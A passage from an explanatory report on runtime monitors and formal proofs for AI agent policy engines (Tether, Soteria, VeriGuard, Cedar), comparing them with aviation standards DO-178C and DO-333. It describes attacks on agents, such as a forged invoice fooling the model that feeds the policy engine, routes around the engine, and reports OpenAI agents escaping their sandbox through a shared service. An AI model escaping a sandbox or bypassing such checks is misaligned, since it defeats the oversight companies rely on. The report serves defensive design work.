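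| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. By the researchers' count, 28 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other depend on the meaning of content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Rules about data flows cannot catch those. Another 36 per cent in the first benchmark and 72 per cent in the second involve background processes or databases, which Tether can currently only block outright.

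The false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 involved secret or sensitive files, often because a command that searched every file had opened them. Because the tests were replays, there are no figures for completed tasks.

The tracing method slowed the experiments considerably, though faster methods exist. Writing the policy may be a bigger obstacle than the slowdown. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for the Linux operating system.

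### Soteria: proofs about a plan

In the "verifier tax" study, agents rarely finished a task safely even when a checker caught most of their violations. He and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the agent a verified plan to follow. Their system, Soteria, has the model write the plan in a small formal language, with steps, branches and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove three things:

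- every tool call meets the tool's stated requirements;
- the plan never reaches a point from which it cannot continue;
- every path through the plan complies with the policy.

For example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer hasn't yet flown any part of the booking. Suppose the plan looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls made along each path through the plan, and tries to prove that an earlier call confirmed no flight had been flown. No path contains such a call, so the proof fails. The model receives an error message identifying the rule and tries again, up to eight times. If it still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

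The model can depart from a plan at any step, so a proof about the plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Soteria therefore has a runtime monitor that checks each call against the same policy formulas and blocks any call that violates them. He et al. used 50 airline tasks to measure the effect of each part. In the table, "success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

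| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan or checks | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same, with runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan contributed little on its own, preventing only three violations for each model. The monitor, which proves nothing about the plan, eliminated the rest. Plans were much easier to prove when they used the reusable parts, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as refunds. With these parts, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

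The full system had no violations in 207 tasks across three benchmarks and four models. This result is limited because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some incorrect formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The gains in completed tasks are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 per cent of airline tasks with Soteria, compared with 56 per cent with the best alternative, and 90.4 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent. Without Soteria's plan, which specified the change to make, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human.

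The advantage was smaller when the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed three retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. On Toolathlon, a set of longer office and programming tasks, Opus completed 30.2 per cent of tasks without checks and 18.6 per cent with Soteria. Many of the extra completions broke a rule, but some of the rules were minor, such as reading a file back after writing it, and a company might prefer to have the task finished.

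Unlike a runtime monitor, Dafny can prove that every successful path through a plan includes a required action, such as reading a file back, although the agent may still stop halfway. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a verified plan. This mode gives more certainty, but it would block even a harmless request to look up a second booking.

Writing the rules for each benchmark took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. Running costs depended on how often the agent needed a new plan. Airline conversations need a new plan at every turn, and their average cost with Opus rose from 32 to 80 US cents per task. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the average fell from 97 to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

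### VeriGuard: proofs about policy code

VeriGuard starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". An AI model writes both a short Python program that returns "allow" or "deny" and the conditions that the program must satisfy. The system then checks the request for ambiguities, runs automatically generated tests, and passes the program to the verifier Nagini.

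Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form {C_pre} *p* {C_post}, which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when program *p* starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. For the vendor rule, C_post might be that the answer is "allow" only if the vendor is on the approved list. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the program.

The proof covers the program but not the information that reaches it. At runtime, another AI model reads the agent's text and fills in the values the program needs, such as the vendor's name. A forged invoice might lead that model to report an approved vendor when the order is for a different vendor. The program would then return "allow", as the proof guarantees for those values. An engine that takes the vendor's ID directly from the tool call avoids this weakness.

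Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack on agents in 10 settings, including finance and commerce. These are the averages for agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| AI model judges compliance directly | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

An ordinary AI judge therefore stopped the attacks just as well without any proof. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard, and much of that advantage came from how it responded to a violation. When it blocked the offending action, agents completed 38.1 per cent of tasks. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, they completed 62.1 per cent, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. The result in the table came from combining the warning with a block on the particular tool call.

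The VeriGuard paper also reports results as each part of the system was added. Attack success had already fallen to zero before the formal verification step, so this benchmark could not show any further safety benefit from the proof. The proof also covers inputs outside the benchmark, but the experiment provides no evidence of how often those inputs matter.

In another test, an agent had to refuse web tasks that particular users were not allowed to perform. VeriGuard was right in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while AGrail, which relies on an AI model's judgment, scored 98.4 per cent. If VeriGuard's programs met their conditions, its errors presumably came from wrong conditions or misread inputs. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a user has to check the conditions by hand, and that Nagini cannot express some complex properties.

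### Amazon's Cedar

Amazon developed Cedar as a general language for deciding who may do what, and has since built software for agents on it. Sistla and colleagues describe Cedar as an example of combining proof with speed. Its designers wrote an exact specification in Lean and a separate, faster engine in an ordinary programming language. They compared the two by differential testing, giving both the same requests and looking for different answers. A proof about the specification therefore applies to the faster engine only as far as those tests show the two agree.

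Cedar also includes an automatic policy analysis, which has its own proof in Lean. This kind of analysis can compare two versions of a policy, so a company that edits its vendor rules could check that the new version allows nothing the old one refused. The analysis covers single requests, not sequences of them.

Cedar keeps no history, so the proof about *s* would also have to cover the program that supplies the running total. In August 2026 Amazon introduced Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier tool calls, so a company can require approval before an order. Strands Box, announced in October, is a sandbox that applies Dogwood's rules to an agent's commands.

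According to Sistla and colleagues, Dogwood can follow data through only a limited number of steps, and Strands Box supports only its own restricted shell and Python. They did not test either system against Tether because these limits prevented both from running the benchmarks. Most of these researchers work at Google, a competitor of Amazon, so their comparison needs independent confirmation. The limits would matter little for a purchasing agent that acts only through a few well-defined tools.

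### Rules that are well formed but wrong

All these proofs depend on someone having translated a policy into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck, because a formula can be valid and still have the wrong meaning. They cite low accuracy figures from Planetarium, a benchmark that asks models to turn descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. GPT-4o's translations were valid in form 96.1 per cent of the time but correct only 24.8 per cent of the time, so about 71 in every 100 would have passed a check of their form and still been wrong.

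GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Planning problems differ from safety policies, so these percentages may not apply to a procurement rule. Still, translations into temporal logic show the same pattern. More than 90 per cent of the formulas are well formed, but errors in meaning persist. For open-ended tasks, Dantas and colleagues found no study that had reduced such errors below 10 per cent.

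The rule on large purchases shows how easily this happens. In notation like Soteria's, it becomes

∀*o*: Order. (*o*.amount > 5,000 → ∃*p*: Approval. (*p* ≺ *o* ∧ *p*.id = *o*.id)).

In words, for every order *o* above EUR 5,000 there is an approval *p* that came before it and has the same order number. Without "*p* ≺ *o*", an approval given the day after the order went out would satisfy the formula. Without "*p*.id = *o*.id", one approval would cover every later order. Both shorter formulas are valid, and a verifier could prove that an engine complies with either.

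Researchers try to catch such errors in several ways. VeriGuard and an earlier translation tool, NL2Spec, look for ambiguities and ask the user about them. This works only if the user notices what is at stake. VeriGuard can also run without a user, in which case an AI model chooses the most plausible interpretation, so a misunderstanding may go undetected. Another approach splits a complex requirement into simpler parts before translating it, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

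He and colleagues reviewed their formulas by hand, going through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This check finds missing rules more reliably than wrong ones, because a formula without "*p* ≺ *o*" still counts as coverage. Their later corrections suggest that a few hours of careful reading is not always enough.

Tether's method is to state the goal separately from the rules and prove that the rules achieve it. A procurement manager could probably judge a goal such as "no supplier outside the list ever receives an order" more easily than 24 interacting rules. A mistake in the rules causes the proof to fail, unless the same mistake is in the goal. That is a real risk if one person or AI model misreads the policy and writes both.

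Test cases offer some protection if they come from people who know the policy. In VeriGuard, an AI model writes the tests from the same request as the program, so the tests and the program may contain the same error. A procurement manager could instead describe an order that somebody approved a day late and another that went out under a different order's approval. The correct formula rejects both orders, while each faulty formula accepts one. The manager could write both cases without reading a formula.

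## Aviation's use of formal proof, and whether agent standards should require it

Aviation regulators have accepted mathematical proof as evidence about flight software for more than a decade. They let manufacturers replace some tests with proofs but do not require proofs. A standard for AI agents could also allow proofs in place of some tests, or it could require proofs, or require only a deterministic block.

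### Software graded by the harm it could cause

Manufacturers usually show that an aircraft's software is acceptable by following DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for the software's level.

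The level depends on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft, which is determined beforehand in a separate safety assessment. The numbers of objectives in the table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, and the examples come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the same five levels in the previous edition.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Example | Objectives |
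|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be unable to fly and land safely | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Fuel management | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | Communication with air traffic control | 62 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 26 |
| E | None | Entertainment | 0 |

Components of one system can have different levels if the manufacturer shows that they do not interfere with each other. In the purchasing agent, the engine that checks orders could have a high level and the supplier search a low one, but only if the search cannot change what the engine does.

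*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It found that this argument relies on the separate safety assessment and on the requirements given to the software team. If those requirements are wrong, the software can meet all 71 objectives and still endanger the aircraft. The report also found that DO-178C often gives no reason why meeting a particular group of objectives should be enough.

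The method nevertheless has a good record. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, reported no deaths from faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous edition of the standard appeared in 1992. This excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement. Manufacturers achieved the record mostly with reviews and tests, so it does not show that safe software needs proof, but they sometimes spent seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

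### How a proof earns credit under DO-333

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, sets out what a manufacturer must show to replace some of its tests with formal analysis. Under the previous edition, a manufacturer could propose this as an alternative method but had to persuade the authority without any agreed criteria. Airbus succeeded with the A380, though apparently not easily, according to a presentation by a member of the group that drafted the supplement. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) summarises the new approach as "as much or as little as you choose". A manufacturer must still do some testing, however much it proves.

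The manufacturer must first show that its formal statements are faithful to the real system. DO-333 calls for a "conservative representation", meaning that whatever is true of the simplified model is also true of the system it represents. Joyce gives the example of a power supply with three inputs. Input *x* turns the power on, *z* turns it off, and *y* can also turn it on. An engineer who leaves out *y* might produce a model in which the power always stays off after *z* until the next *x*, which is false of the real system. A model of the purchasing system that included new orders but not amendments would have the same fault. The agent could place an order for EUR 100 and amend it to EUR 8,000, while the proof still showed that no unapproved order exceeded the limit.

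The method of proof must also be sound, so that it never declares a property true when it may be false. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that a manufacturer generally has to qualify any tool that produces certification evidence, and that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified. Finally, engineers usually prove properties of the source code, so they need to show that these properties still hold in the compiled program that runs on the aircraft.

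Testing also reveals gaps that a proof might hide. Engineers measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and an unused part may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe. For a policy engine they would work roughly as follows:

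- Every requirement has a proof, and the company has justified each assumption behind it, such as the format in which suppliers write prices.
- The requirements specify a result for every possible input, including an order with no amount.
- Data affects only what the design says it should. For example, the text of an invoice has no influence on the running total.
- Every piece of code serves a requirement. Engineers check this partly by hand, looking for leftovers such as a forgotten override for administrators.

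These checks do not reveal every missing requirement. If nobody thought of amendments, the proof and all four checks could succeed without them.

### What proof cost two aircraft makers

Airbus used formal proof instead of some tests on parts of the critical software in the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. For each small function, an engineer writes down what must be true before and after it runs. The code is produced in a separate step, and a theorem prover then tries to show that it meets the description. Airbus keeps its higher-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the assembled software against them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because the tools can repeat the proofs after a change.

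Dassault Aviation experimented with proofs that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions in the flight control software of its Falcon jets. Automatic analysis of number ranges proved about 85 per cent of the assumptions, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. Setting this up took one person about a month. The manual analysis it replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. The proofs therefore saved no time on the first release, but would save roughly nine months over ten releases, unless a large change to the algorithms forced the experts to start again.

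These figures come from people who worked for the two manufacturers, a toolmaker and research organisations, and they describe successful projects. Both manufacturers were also replacing expensive work. A company that has put only a few dozen test orders through its policy engine has no comparable cost to save, so proof would be an extra expense, at least at first.

### Stronger demands in IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria

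IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, goes somewhat further than DO-178C. It grades techniques at each of four safety integrity levels and recommends formal methods more strongly as the level rises. At the fourth level they are "highly recommended". A developer can still use another technique but should justify the choice and agree on it with the assessor. Joyce lists IEC 61508's recognition of formal methods among the likely reasons aviation's standards bodies took up the subject.

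The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires formal evidence at its highest assurance level, EAL7. The developer must supply a formal model of the product's security policy and formal descriptions of its functions and high-level design, and prove that they agree. The code does not need a proof. Developers aim for EAL7 only by choice or because a buyer insists, and most products are evaluated at lower levels.

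An agent standard would therefore demand more than either of these schemes if it required every company that sold or used a policy engine to provide proof of the engine's code.

### A simple monitor around a complex function

Some aircraft functions, particularly those that rely on machine learning, are too complex for the usual assurance methods. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative. The manufacturer leaves the complex function largely unchanged and adds a monitor that switches control to a backup if the function's behaviour becomes unsafe. The approach also works for commercial software that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

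The monitor has no such exemption. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, says that the safety components must meet whatever level a safety assessment assigns. Collins Aerospace's presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which discusses the standard's earlier edition, says that engineers would "ideally" use formal methods to verify the whole arrangement, so proof is desirable here too but not compulsory.

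A drone that must stay inside a permitted area shows why the complex function can go unverified. Suppose the drone is flying straight towards the boundary at *v* = 20 metres per second. The monitor and backup need τ = 0.5 seconds to take over, after which the backup brakes at *a* = 4 metres per second squared. The distance the drone covers before it stops is

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

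If the monitor switches at least 60 metres from the boundary, the drone stays inside. The proof requires accurate figures for position, speed and braking, and it assumes that the drone does not accelerate during the half-second. It assumes nothing else about the machine-learning controller, so it holds even if the controller deliberately steers towards the boundary.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

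Like this monitor, a policy engine is small, and a proof about it can leave out the model. Its job is easier in one respect. A drone can't stop instantly, so its monitor has to act early, but a purchase order can wait. When the engine refuses an order from an unapproved vendor, the company is no worse off than before.

But refusing is not always safe. Suppose the agent orders dialysis fluid for a hospital, and the engine blocks an urgent order because the vendor's ID has changed. No money goes to a fraudster, but patients may go without treatment. An agent moving records between two databases may have deleted some of the originals before the engine stops it, leaving both databases incomplete. In such cases, a theorem that the engine never allows a forbidden action could be true but irrelevant to the harm.

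Designers can sometimes create a backup, as aircraft engineers do. The hospital could keep a standing order with a known supplier, and the database agent could be required to finish copying before it deletes anything. But each backup covers only one task, and a general-purpose agent may be given tasks that nobody prepared a backup for.

The agent's surroundings are also less predictable. The drone's monitor tracks a few quantities that sensors can measure and that are related by physical laws. An agent may reach websites, other agents and stray credentials, and it can gain a new way to make a purchase whenever a supplier adds an ordering page. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a shared service that a list of possible exits, written in advance, could easily have omitted.

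This openness matters more for some claims than for others. If the engine takes the vendor's ID and the amount from fixed fields in the tool call, its proof does not need to assume anything about the wording of an invoice, even a fraudulent one. It is harder to establish that every purchase passes through the engine. Aviation engineers face that problem too, but an aircraft has a fixed set of controls, whereas a company may give its agent a new tool every week.

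### Whether the limits on verifying large models apply

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, warns that "formal verification of large models is not generally achievable". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agreed in its comment.

NIST advises caution about AI systems generally, partly because large models are too complex to analyse or break into simpler parts easily. It also notes that their unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how they will affect the software around them. These difficulties mostly do not apply to a policy engine that treats the model's output as untrusted. For example, the earlier proof about the EUR 5,000 spending limit took a few lines and did not involve the model.

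The Forum's comment helps distinguish the difficulty of specifying what a system should do from the difficulty of proving that it does it. The comment describes an AI classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Nobody can formally verify the classifier, but evaluators can easily specify what it should do because its inputs and outputs are so limited. Both tasks are hard for a general-purpose model and easy for a vendor check. Fair supplier ranking is hard to specify even if a small program outside the model does the ranking.

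The Forum also asked NIST to treat models and whole systems separately, because safeguards around a model change how the system behaves. That is a good reason to examine the safeguards, although the Forum did not propose formal proofs of them.

Some of NIST's caution does apply to small components. The outline describes an organisation that reduces "system security" to the security of the model and so misses the infrastructure. A company could make the same mistake by treating a proof about its engine as a finding about its whole purchasing system. NIST also distinguishes verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it suits its intended use. A proof can establish that the engine enforces a spending limit of EUR 5,000, but validation is needed to determine whether that limit does much to prevent fraud.

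### What current AI standards ask for

NIST's planned standard would not settle whether agent standards should require formal proof. According to its outline, the draft is expected to avoid specific recommendations about methods because they are changing so quickly. NIST intended to pass the draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, and would then have no more influence than other contributors.

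Commenters on the outline asked for different kinds of detail. The Forum wanted separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) asked NIST, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to make adversarial testing central, say more about agents, and introduce a standard classification of severity and risk. Such a classification could become the basis for levels like those in aviation, with stronger evidence required for agents that can do more harm.

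The main public texts from 2026 do not require formal proof. That is true of the EU AI Act as amended in July, the European draft standard on risk management and the six-agency guidance, both from May, and AIUC-1's July release. The Future of Life Institute's March filing to NIST did not call for such a requirement either. Standards for particular industries may be stricter, especially where an agent operates equipment already covered by a safety standard.

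### Three rules for the purchasing agent

Suppose the authors of an agent standard want assurance that the purchasing agent cannot order from unapproved vendors or exceed the spending limit without approval. They might choose one of these rules:

- **Compulsory proof.** The company must have a machine-checked proof that its policy engine enforces both limits.
- **Optional proof.** The company must provide strong evidence that the engine enforces them, and a proof can replace some of the tests.
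- **A block without proof.** The company must send every order through a deterministic check, and ordinary tests of the check are enough.

Faults described earlier show what proof would add.

| Fault | Proof about the engine | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders sent at the same moment are both checked against the old total | Found, if the proof covers simultaneous orders | Found only if a tester gets the timing right |
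| The software reads "4.900" euros as 4.90 | Missed, unless the proof covers how the software reads prices | Found by a test order from a German supplier |
| The agent can buy through a supplier's website | Missed | Found if a tester looks for other routes |
| The rule accepts an approval given a day late | Missed, because the engine follows the rule | Found if somebody tries a late approval |

Proof has the clearest advantage over testing for the first fault, because a tester could send thousands of pairs of orders without hitting the timing that triggers it. Proof helps much less with the other three, so compulsory proof would have to supplement testing. A company with a fixed budget might then pay for the proof by cutting tests that would have found more faults.

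### The case for making proof compulsory

The main argument for requiring formal proof is that attackers look for the rare inputs that testers miss. One flaw in a widely used enforcement engine could expose thousands of companies at once, and customers have no practical way to judge whether a supplier tested it well. Proofs are also taking less work now that AI models can write many of them.

In aviation, the testing that formal proof can replace is long and costly, so manufacturers have a reason to consider proof, and regulators can expect substantial evidence either way. If an agent standard made proof optional but accepted a few dozen test orders instead, hardly any company would choose proof, and the standard would in practice require only a block without proof. The standard could avoid this without making proof compulsory by demanding much more thorough tests, including simultaneous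 orders and deliberate attempts to get around the engine.

Experiments on agents do not yet show how much safety would be gained by requiring proof. VeriGuard's benchmark was too easy to reveal any safety benefit from its proofs. None of the studies described earlier compared a proved engine with an equally well-designed one that had only been thoroughly tested. The case for requiring proof therefore rests on sound reasoning about rare inputs and a guess about how often those inputs matter.

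### Cost and small firms

How much work a proof requires of each company depends mostly on who has to produce it. Suppose a supplier spends six months of one person's work, or about 1,000 hours, proving its engine correct. If the supplier has 1,000 customers, that is one hour of work per customer. A company that wrote its own engine would have to do all 1,000 hours itself, even if its engine were no more complicated.

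Requiring proof would push companies towards a few shared engines. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, and that a compulsory enforcement layer could give a lasting advantage to whoever's design becomes the standard. A two-person company might still be able to compete by buying a verified engine or using a free one, but it might have to rebuild its product around a larger competitor's format for tool calls. If many companies used the same engine, any error in its specification would also affect all of them.

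Grading the requirement, as DO-178C does, would reduce the burden considerably. An agent that only searches catalogues could need no evidence about an engine, like aircraft entertainment software at level E, while one with authority over a hospital's medicines would need a great deal. But the grade would have to change with the agent's permissions, and ideally someone other than the seller would assign it.

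### Whether auditors could judge the proof

Formal proof was hard to assess even in aviation, which had specialist regulators. In 2011 Joyce was unsure what evidence of soundness a manufacturer should give an authority, or how the manufacturer could show, to the authority's satisfaction, that a formal model was conservative. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* reports that manufacturers and authorities were expected to need guidance beyond the supplement. NASA commissioned worked examples that applied three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system. An auditor who normally reads policies and interviews staff would find formal proof much harder to assess.

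An auditor does not have to follow a formal proof, because a program such as Lean can check every step. The auditor needs to understand only what the theorem states and what it assumes. This helps, but the most dangerous mistakes occur in the statement. A formula that omits the requirement that approval come *before* the order differs from the correct one by a few symbols, and Lean will accept a valid proof of either.

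Dividing the work would be more realistic. A specialist laboratory could examine an engine's theorem, assumptions and tools once for each version. The company's ordinary auditor would then confirm that this version was installed, that the agent could place orders only through it, and that its settings matched the assumptions. Those checks require technical skill but not a background in logic.

### When the rules change

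The FAA expects a manufacturer that modifies approved software to analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary verification. This is manageable because aircraft software changes slowly. A procurement department may add vendors every day and revise its spending rules several times a year, and having to renew the proof each time could discourage it from correcting a bad rule.

Most of these changes need no new proof if the engineers word the theorem well. If the theorem states that the engine allows orders only to vendors on the current list, whatever the list contains, it remains valid when the list changes. DO-178C treats configuration data separately from the program, and one of its objectives is for each data file to be correct and complete. Engineers should likewise treat the vendor list as separate data and check that it is correct and complete.

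A new kind of rule, such as a 30-day window for the running total, does need a new proof. But a standard could require that proof only before the engine permits something it used to block. A company could then respond to a fraud the same afternoon by adding a refusal, though it would still need to consider whether the extra refusals might cause harm, as in the hospital.

### False assurance

Buyers may take "formally verified" to mean that the whole agent is safe. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in aircraft systems already in service tend to lie in the requirements, not the code. If the same is true of purchasing agents, requiring proof would concentrate effort on the code, which is already the part least likely to fail, and the label would make buyers less likely to question the rest.

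Proofs can mislead buyers in the same way that test results and certificates can, so standards should control how sellers describe proofs rather than reject them as evidence. A standard could require sellers to publish the theorem in ordinary language next to its assumptions, so that buyers can ask whether those assumptions hold. For example, a seller might write, "The engine never lets unapproved orders exceed EUR 5,000 in total, provided that every order passes through it and it reads each price correctly."

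### Where each rule fits

For this purchasing agent, the most useful requirement would be a deterministic check. The check stops ordinary bad orders, such as those to unlisted vendors, and an auditor can confirm that it exists. The standard should also require testing for ways to bypass the check.

Allowing formal proof in place of some tests is a sensible addition if those tests are demanding. It would benefit suppliers that can prove their engines correct without making every company hire a specialist, and regulators would gain the experience with agents that they currently lack.

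Requiring formal proof is easiest to justify for an engine that many organisations share, that rarely changes, and that enforces a precise rule to guard against severe and irreversible harm. An engine that releases payments for hundreds of banks might qualify, but one that checks a single company's orders for pumps probably would not. The same supplier could still sell the same verified engine to the banks and the company.
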